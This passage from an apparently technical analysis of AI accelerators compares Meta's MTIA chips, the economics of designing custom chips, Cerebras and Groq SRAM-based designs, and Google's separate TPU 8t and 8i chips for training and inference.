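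MTIA 2i's LPDDR memory made the chip cheap but unsuitable for language models, which soon became the most important new workload. Llama 2 7B takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so reading it from LPDDR, as the chip must do for each new token, takes at least 68 milliseconds. The chip therefore missed Meta's limit of 60 milliseconds per token, although it could process prompts quickly enough.

MTIA 300, which trains recommendation models, has HBM and has its network hardware in the chip package. Training these models requires hundreds of chips to exchange data frequently. On a GPU, this communication occupies some of the processing blocks that do the arithmetic, but MTIA 300 has 16 separate engines for it. According to Meta (2026), simultaneous communication slows its matrix multiplication by less than 0.5%, compared with more than 20% on some GPUs. On a production model with 150 billion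 parameters, 40 of the chips spent about a quarter as much time communicating as an equivalent GPU cluster.

The later chips look much more like Nvidia's and AMD's. MTIA 400 has two compute dies, eight stacks of HBM and a 72-chip scale-up domain. MTIA 450 and 500 keep the same racks but greatly increase memory bandwidth to speed up decode. With 8-bit weights, MTIA 500 could decode a 70-billion-parameter model for one user at up to 394 tokens per second, compared with 274 on Rubin.

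Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) reports that the company has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. Stanciuc's *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (2026) reports that Meta planned to start producing another MTIA design in September 2026 as it roughly doubled its computing capacity.

### From specification to volume production

A chip project starts with a specification of the target workloads, speed, memory, power and price. Architects simulate possible layouts before anyone designs a circuit. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes a detailed model of how language models compute and communicate, which let engineers develop the Maia 200 chip, network and software together.

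Logic designers then describe the circuits in a specialized programming language. Verification engineers run huge numbers of tests on simulations of the chip to find errors while they are still much cheaper to fix. Other engineers decide where to place billions of transistors and how to wire them so that signals arrive on time. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out.

The factory makes masks, which cost tens of millions of dollars on a leading process, and then takes several months to produce wafers. Engineers test these first chips, called first silicon, with real software. If they find a serious error that software can't avoid, they must correct the layout, pay for new masks and wait months for another batch. Volume production follows once the chips, packages and servers pass their tests. Google's first TPU took only 15 months, but it was a simple chip by today's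 standards. Meta says chips often reach production two years after it projects the workload they are designed for.

Meta initially designed MTIA 2i to run at 1.1 GHz, but tests on about 3,000 chips showed that it could safely run at 1.35 GHz. A later stress test exposed a flaw that made about 1% of the tested servers lose contact with a chip. Engineers traced the flaw to parts of the system that were each waiting for another to finish, and avoided it by having the chip keep certain data in its own SRAM. Coburn and colleagues say such fixes take much longer with another company's GPU. Meta released 23 firmware updates for MTIA 2i in 2024, compared with one or two a year for its GPUs.

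Even the largest buyers don't design and produce their chips alone. Broadcom, which works with Google, Meta and OpenAI, can turn a customer's logic design into a layout ready for manufacturing, supply the circuits that send data between chips, and manage production. Marvell sells similar services and has worked with Amazon. TSMC makes the wafers and joins the dies to HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These suppliers all charge their own margins, so a custom chip avoids only Nvidia's.

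### How many chips repay the design

The number of chips a company must deploy to recover its design cost is

N = F / (k × P − c)

where F is the cost of designing the chip and its software, P is the price of a GPU, c is the cost of each custom chip, including suppliers' margins, and k is the amount of work a custom chip does relative to the GPU. The inputs below are illustrative, since none of these companies publishes its full costs.

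| Case | F | P | c | k | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1 billion | $35,000 | $15,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Design costs twice as much | $2 billion | $35,000 | $15,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Dearer memory for the custom chip | $1 billion | $35,000 | $20,000 | 1 | 67,000 |
| GPU price falls by 30% | $1 billion | $24,500 | $15,000 | 1 | 105,000 |
| Custom chip does 70% as much work | $1 billion | $35,000 | $15,000 | 0.7 | 105,000 |
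| Custom chip does half as much work | $1 billion | $35,000 | $15,000 | 0.5 | 400,000 |

The chip's performance matters more than the design budget. Doubling the budget doubles the number of chips needed to break even, but halving the performance raises that number eightfold, and below 43% of the GPU's performance the project never breaks even. The formula leaves out electricity and data center space, so it makes slow chips look better than they are, since more of them have to run to do the same work.

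Delay has a similar effect. Nvidia's 16-bit speed per GPU has doubled about every two years since the H100. If GPU prices stayed the same, a one-year delay would reduce a custom chip's performance relative to the latest GPU to about 71% of what it would have been on time. In the starting case, that alone would raise the number of chips needed from 50,000 to about 103,000.

By a rough estimate, Meta's fleet of hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips is probably large enough to recover the cost of designing them. Three MTIA 2i chips replace one GPU at 44% lower cost. If owning and running that GPU costs $40,000, Meta saves $17,600 per GPU replaced, or about $5,900 per MTIA chip. It would then need about 170,000 chips to recover $1 billion, and a small chip without HBM should cost less than $1 billion to design.

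*Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026) gives a much larger estimate, which it takes from a major bank. To save that much at the starting case's $20,000 per chip, Meta would have to deploy 425,000 large chips in place of GPUs in 2027 alone. That is possible for a company of Meta's size, but only if MTIA 450 and 500 arrive on schedule and perform about as well as the GPUs they replace.

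### Late and cancelled chips

Several of these companies have trouble keeping to schedule. Reuters reported in 2025 that Microsoft's next chip, code-named Braga and later named Maia 200, would reach mass production at least six months late because of design changes, staff shortages and high turnover. The Decoder adds that engineers faced last-minute feature requests and that managers froze the design despite internal concerns. The reports also predicted that the chip would fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell, which proved true at 16-bit precision but too pessimistic at 8-bit.

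Meta has abandoned or shelved several chip projects. TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* says that Meta's first MTIA worked well on small recommendation models but poorly on larger ones, and that Meta decided not to use it widely. In early 2026 Meta scrapped Olympus, its most advanced training chip, according to a report in The Information cited in Molla's *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip*. SemiAnalysis attributes the cancellation to an overambitious package and system and to software that was far from ready. It says Meta now plans to tape out a replacement, Phoebe, in 2028, but some people at the company think Meta could eventually cancel that too.

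A separate chip project with Samsung stopped in June at Meta's request, according to Korean reports described in *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung* (Farooqui, 2026). A company that cancels half its designs late in development has to recover the cost of two designs from each one it deploys.

Meta responds to changing workloads by releasing a chip about every six months. It reuses dies, racks and network equipment, so engineers can replace one part without redesigning the rest. This should reduce the damage from a wrong prediction about workloads, but it gives each version less time to recover its costs. The plan therefore depends on reuse making each new version much cheaper than a full design.

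Competitors also improve their chips while a custom chip is in development. In March 2026, Meta said MTIA 450 would have much higher bandwidth than leading commercial products, which then had about 8 TB/s. When Meta deploys the chip in early 2027, its 18.4 TB/s will be slightly below Rubin's 19.2 TB/s and well below the 23.3 TB/s of AMD's MI455X.

Custom chips offer limited protection from shortages as well. Trainium3, Maia 200 and the newer MTIA chips all need HBM and advanced packaging, so their owners compete with Nvidia and AMD for both. MTIA 2i did not use HBM, but Meta had to add it to later chips to run language models. Meta also still buys GPUs on a large scale. Tom's Hardware reports that the company disclosed a $100 billion infrastructure agreement with AMD two weeks before presenting its new MTIA chips.

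### Selling to outsiders

Until recently, most evidence on the economics of these chips came from their owners, who set the internal prices and choose which workloads to move to them. Outside customers can choose between a custom chip and a GPU, so their decisions are more independent evidence. In late 2026, Google and Amazon were both expanding sales to these customers.

Parekh reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will rent them out from 2027, making it the first large cloud company other than Google to do so. Parekh also puts Anthropic's TPU commitments at roughly $400 billion. That total includes $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, $114.5 billion for Google Cloud, which may cover other services, and at least $125 billion of estimated future spending. Only the leases, less than half of the total, are clearly both firm and for TPUs.

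Amazon has so far rented out Trainium through its own cloud. Its custom-chip business, which includes ordinary processors, passed $25 billion in annualized revenue by mid-2026, as Chen (2026) reports in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) says direct sales will begin in late 2027. Amazon is testing the chips in data centers it doesn't run and plans to sell complete systems, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026).

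Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) argue in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Nvidia's large markups leave Amazon plenty of room to undercut it. Sales to outside customers would also spread the design cost over more chips. But those customers will pay Amazon's margin, so they will save less than Amazon does on chips for its own use. Nvidia could also respond by cutting prices.

The demand is strong evidence that these chips are good enough for leading AI companies, but weaker evidence that they are better than GPUs. Accelerators are scarce, so an AI company may buy whatever it can get. Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, their most important outside customer. OpenAI is adding TPUs to a much larger commitment to Nvidia, which Parekh puts at roughly $600 billion through 2030.

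Selling to outside customers also weakens the original case for a custom chip, since Amazon can't drop a feature just because its own programs don't need it. Research training is especially demanding, because researchers keep trying new model designs. In *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) tested Trainium3 for a couple of weeks. They liked its new training software but ran into bugs and found the software far less mature than Nvidia's.

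## The case for keeping the model in on-chip memory: Cerebras and Groq

The newest chips from Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, like those from Nvidia and AMD, read the weights from HBM at every step of decode. On Nvidia's H200, this limits a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights to 69 tokens per second for one user. Cerebras and Groq set out to remove that limit by storing the weights in SRAM beside the arithmetic units. Cerebras's current wafer design can read its entire memory in 1 to 2 microseconds and the newest Groq chip in about 3, compared with 29 milliseconds for an H200.

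SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit than DRAM, so a chip of ordinary size holds only a small fraction of a large model. Cerebras responded by making the chip enormous, and Groq by using hundreds of chips.

### A whole wafer as one chip

A factory normally prints many copies of a die on a wafer and saws them apart along narrow gaps called scribe lines. Cerebras leaves the dies joined and runs wires across the gaps. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) describes the company's third-generation processor, the WSE-3, as a grid of 84 identical dies. Together they form a 21.5 cm square with an area of 46,225 mm², 57 times that of the H100's die.

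SRAM fills half of this area, and 900,000 working cores take up the rest. Each core reads its own SRAM of about 49 KB, and the combined bandwidth is 21 PB/s, more than 4,000 times the H200's. The cores exchange data over a mesh that covers the wafer.

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a piece of silicon this large would have about 46 defects and practically no chance of being perfect. The WSE-3 tolerates defects because each core measures only about 0.05 mm², so a typical defect ruins very little, and 70,000 of the wafer's 970,000 cores are spares. Data has to travel around the dead cores, so Cerebras orders custom masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers. Xie and colleagues report that nearly every wafer is usable, although the extra masks add noticeably to the cost.

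The WSE-3 draws about 25 kW at roughly 1 volt, a current of about 25,000 amperes, which can't come in from the edges of such a large chip. Cerebras instead mounts 84 power converters, one for each die, behind the wafer, so the current enters through its face. A liquid-cooled copper plate presses against the other face. The silicon, the copper and the circuit board expand at different rates as they warm up, which could crack an ordinary package of this size, so the plate is free to slide against the wafer.

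The weakest part of the design is its connection to other devices. A WSE-3 can exchange only 150 GB/s with them, a sixth of what a Blackwell GPU can send over NVLink. The wiring across the scribe lines works only if all 84 dies are identical, so Cerebras can't put network circuits in the outer dies alone. It would have to put them in every die, and the circuits in the middle dies would block the mesh without reaching the wafer's edge.

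### The WSE-3 Turbo and the CS-4

SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, which is a serious problem for a company that depends on them. Cerebras's first wafer had 18 GB of SRAM and its second had 40 GB, but the WSE-3 has only 44 GB despite its newer process. Moving to 3 nanometres would add little or no capacity. In August 2026, Cerebras therefore kept the same silicon and doubled its clock speed. The table is based on ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026).

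| | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM (GB) | 44 | 44 |
| SRAM bandwidth (PB/s) | 21 | 43.2 |
| Bandwidth to other devices (GB/s) | 150 | 300 |
| Delay between wafers (microseconds) | 5 | 2 |
| System | CS-3, one wafer | CS-4, three wafers |

Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOP/s at 16 bits for the WSE-3 and 250 PFLOP/s for the Turbo, but both figures assume that the chip skips a large majority of its multiplications because they involve zeros. Xie and colleagues put the WSE-3's dense speed at 15.6 PFLOP/s, which implies 31 for the Turbo, while The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives 25 for the Turbo. By either estimate, one Rubin GPU does more dense arithmetic per second at 4 bits than the whole Turbo wafer does at 16.

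The faster clock also needs far more power. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimate in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that a rack of three wafers draws 125–135 kW, and conclude that performance per watt has improved slightly at best. Cerebras (2026) claims up to ten times the CS-3's throughput per watt, based on internal tests and projections. Much of that gain may come from running prefill on AMD or Amazon chips, as the CS-4 is designed to do, since a higher clock speed can't produce an improvement that large.

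### Groq's processor and its move to Nvidia

Jonathan Ross, a former Google engineer who worked on the original TPU, founded Groq in 2016. Its chip, the Language Processing Unit (LPU), relies on the compiler much more than the TPU does. On a GPU, the time a step takes depends on which warp the hardware runs next and whether the data is already in a cache. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, Groq removed all the hardware that makes such decisions while a program runs. The compiler schedules every data movement in advance, down to the clock cycle.

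The chip consists of strips that each do one kind of work, such as storing data, multiplying matrices or handling vectors. Instructions move vertically through the strips while data streams across them horizontally (jianyuh, 2026, *Nvidia Inference*). The compiler's timetable also includes when each number will arrive over the links from other LPUs, so the receiving chip can use the number immediately, without first exchanging signals with the sender. This makes it practical to spread one layer over many chips and read from all their memories at once.

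In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross along with Groq's president and other staff, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025). Groq stayed independent under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) cites a Groq investor who put the price at $20 billion.

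Nvidia now sells the chip as part of its Vera Rubin line. Each LPU has 500 MB of SRAM with 150 TB/s of bandwidth, and a Groq 3 LPX rack holds 256 of them, for a total of 128 GB and about 40 PB/s (Nvidia). In one arrangement, Rubin GPUs handle prefill and the attention step of decode, which needs memory for large KV caches. The LPUs handle the feed-forward layers and experts, which hold most of the weights (Nvidia). The two kinds of chip must therefore exchange data in every layer for every token.

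### Fitting the model into SRAM

With 8-bit weights, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 GB, more than one wafer's 44 GB. Two wafers can hold it with 18 GB left over, enough for the KV caches of 13 conversations of 4,096 tokens each. A single H200 has room for the weights and 52 such conversations. One conversation of 131,072 tokens needs 42.9 GB of cache, which is more than the two wafers have left. On LPUs, the weights alone would fill 140 chips.

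Cerebras uses pipelining, in which each wafer permanently holds some of the model's layers and sends its output to the next wafer. Streaming the weights in from outside would be too slow, because 70 GB would take nearly half a second to cross a 150 GB/s link, and the wafer would need them again for the next token. For one token of Llama 3 70B, the output passed between wafers is about 16 KB and takes 0.1 microseconds to transmit, so the fixed delay of a few microseconds matters much more than the bandwidth. Cerebras ran this model on four wafers, the number needed at 16 bits per weight.

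Even at 4 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model fills 12 wafers or 1,000 LPUs, about four LPX racks, before counting any KV cache.

*How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) describes a larger case, Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, each of its 93 layers takes up about 16 GB. Sixty-nine of them use a form of attention that keeps a small, fixed-size summary instead of a growing KV cache, so two of these layers fit on a wafer. The other 24 use ordinary attention and get a wafer each, which leaves 28 GB per wafer for KV caches. The total is 35 + 24 = 59 wafers.

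Each token must pass through all 59 in turn. At 2 microseconds per transfer, this adds about 0.12 milliseconds per token, which would limit output to 8,500 tokens per second if the wafers computed instantly. The delay is tolerable at the 1,000–2,000 tokens per second that Cerebras advertises for models of this size.

Capacity and cost are harder problems. If only one person uses the system, 58 of the 59 wafers are idle at any moment. Cerebras fills the pipeline by having each wafer work on a different request, but every request needs its own KV cache, and the SRAM left after loading the weights limits how many requests can run at once. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 wafers to run with its full context of a million tokens and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The larger system would cost more than $20 million and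 draw 1 MW.

Running Kimi K3 on 59 wafers would take 20 CS-4 racks, which would draw about 2.6 MW. The wafers would have 2.6 TB of SRAM in total. By comparison, one rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 TB of HBM, enough to store the model's weights more than 13 times over.

### Speed for each user and total output

Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory do generate tokens faster. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports 981 output tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* measured the same model on a group of H200 GPUs. The GPUs produced 137 tokens per second with one request. With 32 requests, they produced 1,558 in total, but only 49 for each user.

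The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the LPX at about 3,400 tokens per second on Google's Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens. Nvidia says this was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. However, StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that Nvidia supplied a private, pre-release service for the test, while its competitors' results came from live public services. Gemma is also small enough to fit easily in one LPX rack at 8 bits per weight.

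These speeds are still far below what SRAM bandwidth would allow. The WSE-3 needs only 0.74 operations per byte to reach peak speed, and single-user decode with 8-bit weights performs 2, so arithmetic becomes the limit before memory does. The arithmetic limit is still around 110,000 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the time probably goes to delays in moving small results across and between wafers. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to be 20 to 40 times as fast per user as a Blackwell GPU system, which is a large gain but a tiny fraction of the difference in bandwidth.

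Evidence on throughput per dollar is weaker, because it depends on estimated prices. Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 CS-3 systems cost about as much as five Nvidia GB300 racks, which contain 360 GPUs. The chips' peak ratings then give this comparison:

| | 24 CS-3 systems | Five GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 1.1 TB of SRAM | 100 TB of HBM |
| Bandwidth (PB/s) | 504 | 2.9 |
| Dense 16-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | 375 | 900 |
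| Power of the processors alone (kW) | 600 | 504 |

For the same money, the wafers have about 175 times the GPUs' bandwidth, but less than half their arithmetic speed and just over a third of their arithmetic per watt. The difference in memory capacity matters most for total output. After loading DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits per weight, the wafers would have about 0.26 TB left for KV caches, while each GB300 rack could hold a copy of the model and still have 19 TB free. The GPUs can therefore serve far more users at once and should produce more tokens per dollar, as long as users accept ordinary speeds.

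Some users will pay much more for faster output. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that was originally 2.5 times as fast. SemiAnalysis, the firm that published the cost estimates above, spent 80% of its AI budget on that mode in April 2026. At such prices, a faster system can earn as much as a slower one even if it produces several times fewer tokens per dollar of hardware.

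### Whether models have outgrown SRAM

Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, object that models have outgrown SRAM, and they are right that both companies had to add external DRAM. Each CS-3 comes with a separate server with 6 TB of ordinary DRAM for KV caches, and an LPX rack has 12 TB. But Cerebras still keeps the weights in SRAM, so the external DRAM adds capacity without bringing back the bottleneck the wafer was meant to remove.

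OpenAI's purchases are the strongest evidence against the objection. In December 2025 it agreed to buy 750 MW of computing from Cerebras. The first result, in February 2026, was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of OpenAI's coding model that handled only text and had a context limit of 128,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *13 posts tagged “cerebras”*). By August, Cerebras was also running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, though, because it has lent Cerebras money and could end up owning as much as 12% of the company.

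Long contexts are still a weakness. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found that almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026. They expect OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to 256,000 tokens on the wafers, although the model can handle a million. Better compression of the KV cache would help, and DeepSeek's recent models have already improved it greatly.

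Both designs now rely on chips with HBM for part of the work. AMD (2026) announced in July that its Helios racks would work alongside Cerebras wafers, with the wafers generating the tokens. According to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Cerebras also plans to stack DRAM directly on the wafer in its CS-6, apparently to cut back the SRAM and use the space for more arithmetic.

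## Whether training, serving and personal devices need different chips

Nvidia and AMD pair their GPUs with Groq or Cerebras chips because neither kind handles a whole request well. In 2026, Google also split its TPU into one version for training and another for inference, and Amazon paired Trainium with a second chip for decode. However, most accelerators in use still do every job.

A company with one kind of chip can train and serve models on the same hardware and move chips between jobs as demand changes. The manufacturer also spreads one design cost over more units. Amazon, for example, launched Trainium for training but came to use it heavily for inference, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025).

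### What each job needs

The argument for separate chips is that each job runs into a different limit.

| | Training | Prefill | Decode | Phone or laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Very high | Very high | Low, unless the batch is large | High for prompts, low for answers |
| Memory size | About 16 bytes per weight, plus intermediate results | Weights and the caches of current prompts | Weights and every user's cache | A few GB, shared with other programs |
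| Memory bandwidth | Moderate | Low for long prompts | Very high | As high as a few watts allow |
| Network | Bandwidth matters most | Bandwidth, to pass on the cache | Delay matters most | None |
| Precision | Mostly 16 or 8 bits, with some 32-bit sums | 8 or 4 bits | 8 or 4 bits | Often 4-bit weights |

The 16 bytes per weight come from a common training recipe that stores, for each weight, a 16-bit copy, a 32-bit copy, a 16-bit correction and two 32-bit running averages. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes up 1.1 TB during training, but only 70 GB when it runs with 8-bit weights. But developers spread training over so many chips that each one may still need less memory than a chip used for decode.

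Some types of memory would suit inference but not training. Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash memory like HBM. One stack would hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM stack, and deliver about 1.6 TB/s. Flash wears out after repeated writing, which matters little for weights that stay fixed during inference. Training rewrites every weight at each update, so it would wear the flash out.

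### Google's TPU 8t and TPU 8i

Google announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference in April 2026. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google had predicted the growth in inference several years earlier, and that the rise of AI agents made separate chips worthwhile. According to ServeTheHome, Google rejected a single compromise chip because circuits that a job doesn't use still take up area and part of the power budget.

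The table's figures come from Google, from Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* and, for the 8i's pod, from heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| HBM (GB) | 216 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| SRAM (MB) | 128 | 384 |
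| Network | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Chips per pod | 9,600 | 1,152 |

The 8t has six stacks of HBM. Google gave the 8i, its inference chip, eight because decode needs more bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. At 4 bits, the roofline corner is about 1,930 operations per byte on the 8t and 1,170 on the 8i. With a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight, the 8i could decode up to 123 tokens per second for one user, compared with 93 on the 8t.

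The 8i also has three times as much SRAM, at 384 MB. Google Cloud says this lets it keep a larger KV cache on the chip, so its cores spend less time waiting during long-context decoding. Vahdat says Google sized the SRAM for the caches of reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. But at DeepSeek-V3's 70 KB per token, the SRAM holds only about 5,500 tokens, and a single conversation of 131,072 tokens would fill the SRAM of 24 chips. A system with many long conversations must still keep most of its caches in HBM.

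Both chips have twice Ironwood's link bandwidth, but their networks are laid out differently. The 8t keeps the torus, which suits the large sums computed across chips in training, while the other chip uses a layout called Boardfly. For 1,024 chips, Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* gives the longest route as 16 steps on a torus and 7 on Boardfly. Boardfly puts four chips on a board and eight boards in a group. It links every pair of chips on a board, every pair of boards in a group and every pair of groups in a pod. A message between groups needs at most three steps to reach the chip linked to the other group, one step to cross and three more to reach its destination.

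The shorter routes matter because decode exchanges small messages very often. If each step takes half a microsecond, and a model has 61 layers with two exchanges in each, waiting for the longest route at every exchange adds 0.98 milliseconds per token on the torus and 0.43 on Boardfly. Those delays alone would limit each user to about 1,000 tokens per second on the torus and 2,300 on Boardfly. In training, a 100 MB message takes a millisecond to send over a 100 GB/s link, so the 8-microsecond delay of the torus's longest route would add less than 1%.

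The 8i also has a separate engine for operations that combine results from many chips, such as adding up partial sums. ServeTheHome reports that the engine sits on the input-output die next to the network hardware, so the data doesn't travel to the compute die or through HBM. Google (2026) says this cuts the delay on the chip by up to a factor of five. The engine replaces the SparseCores, so Google recommends the 8t for recommendation models.

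Training also needs far more chips per pod than serving. All the chips in a training run have to combine their corrections to the same weights, and a pod of 9,600 gives them 2 PB of shared HBM. For serving, a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight fits in the HBM of two 8i chips, although a real system would use more for speed and KV caches. Google can serve more users by running more copies of the model, and the copies don't need to exchange data.

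These changes match much of what Ma and Patterson asked for in January 2026. They wrote that no GPU or TPU had been designed solely for language-model inference, and that earlier inference versions were scaled-down training systems. The 8i made that largely out of date within four months, although "solely" is still debatable because Google also sells it for reinforcement learning. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* points out that some earlier TPU generations also had separate training and inference versions. However, the v5e had less bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than the v5p, its training counterpart, whereas decode needs more than training does.

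### How far the two TPUs really differ

Vahdat stresses that both chips can run a range of workloads, and their specifications support this. The 8t has 24% less memory bandwidth than the 8i, and the 8i has 20% less arithmetic throughput than the 8t. Google also sells the 8t's silicon with a Boardfly network as the 8tx, for confidential inference. This suggests that an operator can gain a good deal by changing the network and keeping the same die.

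Google's performance claims don't isolate the benefit of the split. Google says the 8i delivers 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood, but Ironwood is a generation older and has no native 4-bit arithmetic. Memory bandwidth per chip rose only about 16%, so most of the gain must come from something else. A better test would compare the 8i with the 8t serving the same model. Google's claim that the 8t has nearly three times the computing power per pod has a similar problem, because it compares 121 million TFLOP/s at 4 bits with Ironwood's 42.5 million at 8 bits.

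In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8i Max, which puts two 8i chips in one package for agents with long contexts. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* says it doubles the 8i's arithmetic, SRAM and HBM bandwidth and fits twice the silicon in the same rack space. Tom's Hardware calculates that this should give about 20.2 PFLOP/s, 768 MB of SRAM and 17.2 TB/s of HBM bandwidth, but Google had not published detailed specifications. Because all three double, the balance between arithmetic and memory stays the same, and the benefit is that two chips' worth of memory is closer together.

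Google can afford several versions of the TPU because it uses so many itself and now has outside buyers too. Vahdat (2026) counts nearly 100 customers in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. ServeTheHome describes the 8t's layout as very similar to earlier designs, so the second chip probably cost much less than one designed from scratch. Google Cloud still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon" in November.

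### Prefill and decode on separate machines

An operator can also run the two phases of inference on separate machines. One group processes prompts (prefill) and sends the finished KV caches over the network to another group, which generates the answers (decode). Ma and Patterson report that prefill and decode often run on different servers already.

Using separate machines to process prompts and generate answers helps even without specialized hardware. On an H200, a 70-billion-parameter model takes at least 14 seconds to process a prompt of 100,000 tokens. If the same GPU is also generating answers for other users, they either wait or share its time with the prompt. With separate machines, those users get their answers at a steady speed, and the operator can choose a different batch size for each phase.

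The cost is an extra copy of the weights and the transfer of the cache. Transfer time is

t = n × c / W

where n is the number of prompt tokens, c the bytes of cache per token and W the bandwidth of the link. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, c is 327,680 bytes. Over a 50 GB/s network card:

| Prompt (tokens) | Cache (GB) | Transfer time (seconds) | Minimum prefill time on one H200 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
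| 4,096 | 1.3 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 131,072 | 42.9 | 0.86 | 18.5 |

The transfer takes about 5% as long as the prefill, and software can hide most of it by sending each layer's cache while the chip works on the next layer. With DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache, the longer transfer would take only 0.18 seconds. But with faster chips, the transfer can become the bottleneck. At its dense 4-bit peak, a Rubin GPU would need about 4 microseconds of arithmetic per prompt token for the 70-billion-parameter model, while the 50 GB/s card would need 6.6 microseconds to send that token's cache, so the GPU would need a faster link or a smaller cache.

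Once the phases run on separate machines, each can use a chip designed for it. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill, planned with 128 GB of GDDR7, the cheaper memory used in graphics cards, and up to 30 PFLOP/s at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis put its memory bandwidth at about 2 TB/s, roughly a tenth of Rubin's. That would be enough for prefill. A 4,096-token prompt with 4-bit weights allows about 16,000 operations per byte of weights read, so 2 TB/s could support about 32 PFLOP/s.

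Nvidia planned to sell the CPX from the end of 2026 but seems to have shelved it in favour of the Groq racks. This makes sense because an ordinary Rubin GPU already handles prefill well. The CPX would mainly have saved money on memory, while the Groq chips improve the phase in which a GPU is weakest.

Amazon made a similar choice in December 2026 with Trainium3SR, now in limited preview. Trainium3 handles prefill, and a new chip with a lot of SRAM handles decode. Dotson reports that Amazon's model Ergo produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the two chips together. Because 2,200 is a peak, the usual gain may be smaller than 5.5 times.

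More memory bandwidth probably doesn't fully explain the new chip's advantage. Xie and colleagues describe Ergo as a mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights per token. At 8 bits per weight, generating 2,200 tokens per second for one user would require reading weights at about 121 TB/s. Twenty-five Trainium3 chips together have that much bandwidth, and Amazon can connect 144. But spreading each layer over more chips adds delays, and some of the new chip's advantage may come from avoiding those delays.

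### Reinforcement learning and changing demand

Reinforcement learning makes the division between training and inference less clear because it involves both. A language model writes answers using ordinary decode, software scores them, and an ordinary training update changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The share of time each part takes varies widely. Generation needs about 2 operations per weight per token and the update about 6. If the update runs at 40% of a chip's peak speed and generation at 25%, generation takes about a third of the total time. With longer contexts, generation might reach only 5% of peak and would then take almost three quarters. An operator who buys a different chip for each part has to guess the right mix when buying, while one with a single kind of chip can move machines between the two parts.

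Google uses the 8i for the generation part, so the training chips must send it new weights after every update. Sending a trillion 8-bit weights over 100 links of 50 GB/s each takes about 0.2 seconds, which is short compared with the time needed to generate thousands of long answers. The difficulty is therefore keeping both groups of chips busy.

The right ratio of prefill to decode machines is just as unstable. With a 4,096-token prompt, an H200 needs at least 0.58 seconds for prefill. At the best decode rate in the earlier example, 1,800 tokens per second across all users, a 500-token answer takes 0.28 seconds of the GPU's time and a reasoning model's 5,000-token answer takes 2.8 seconds. The operator would need about two prefill machines for every decode machine in the first case, and about five decode machines for every prefill machine in the second.

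A chip has to stay useful through several such changes, because designers choose its features about two years before production and it then stays in use for years. Amazon began with separate lines for inference and training, later used Trainium for both, and has now added a decode chip. Nvidia apparently cancelled the CPX less than a year after announcing it.

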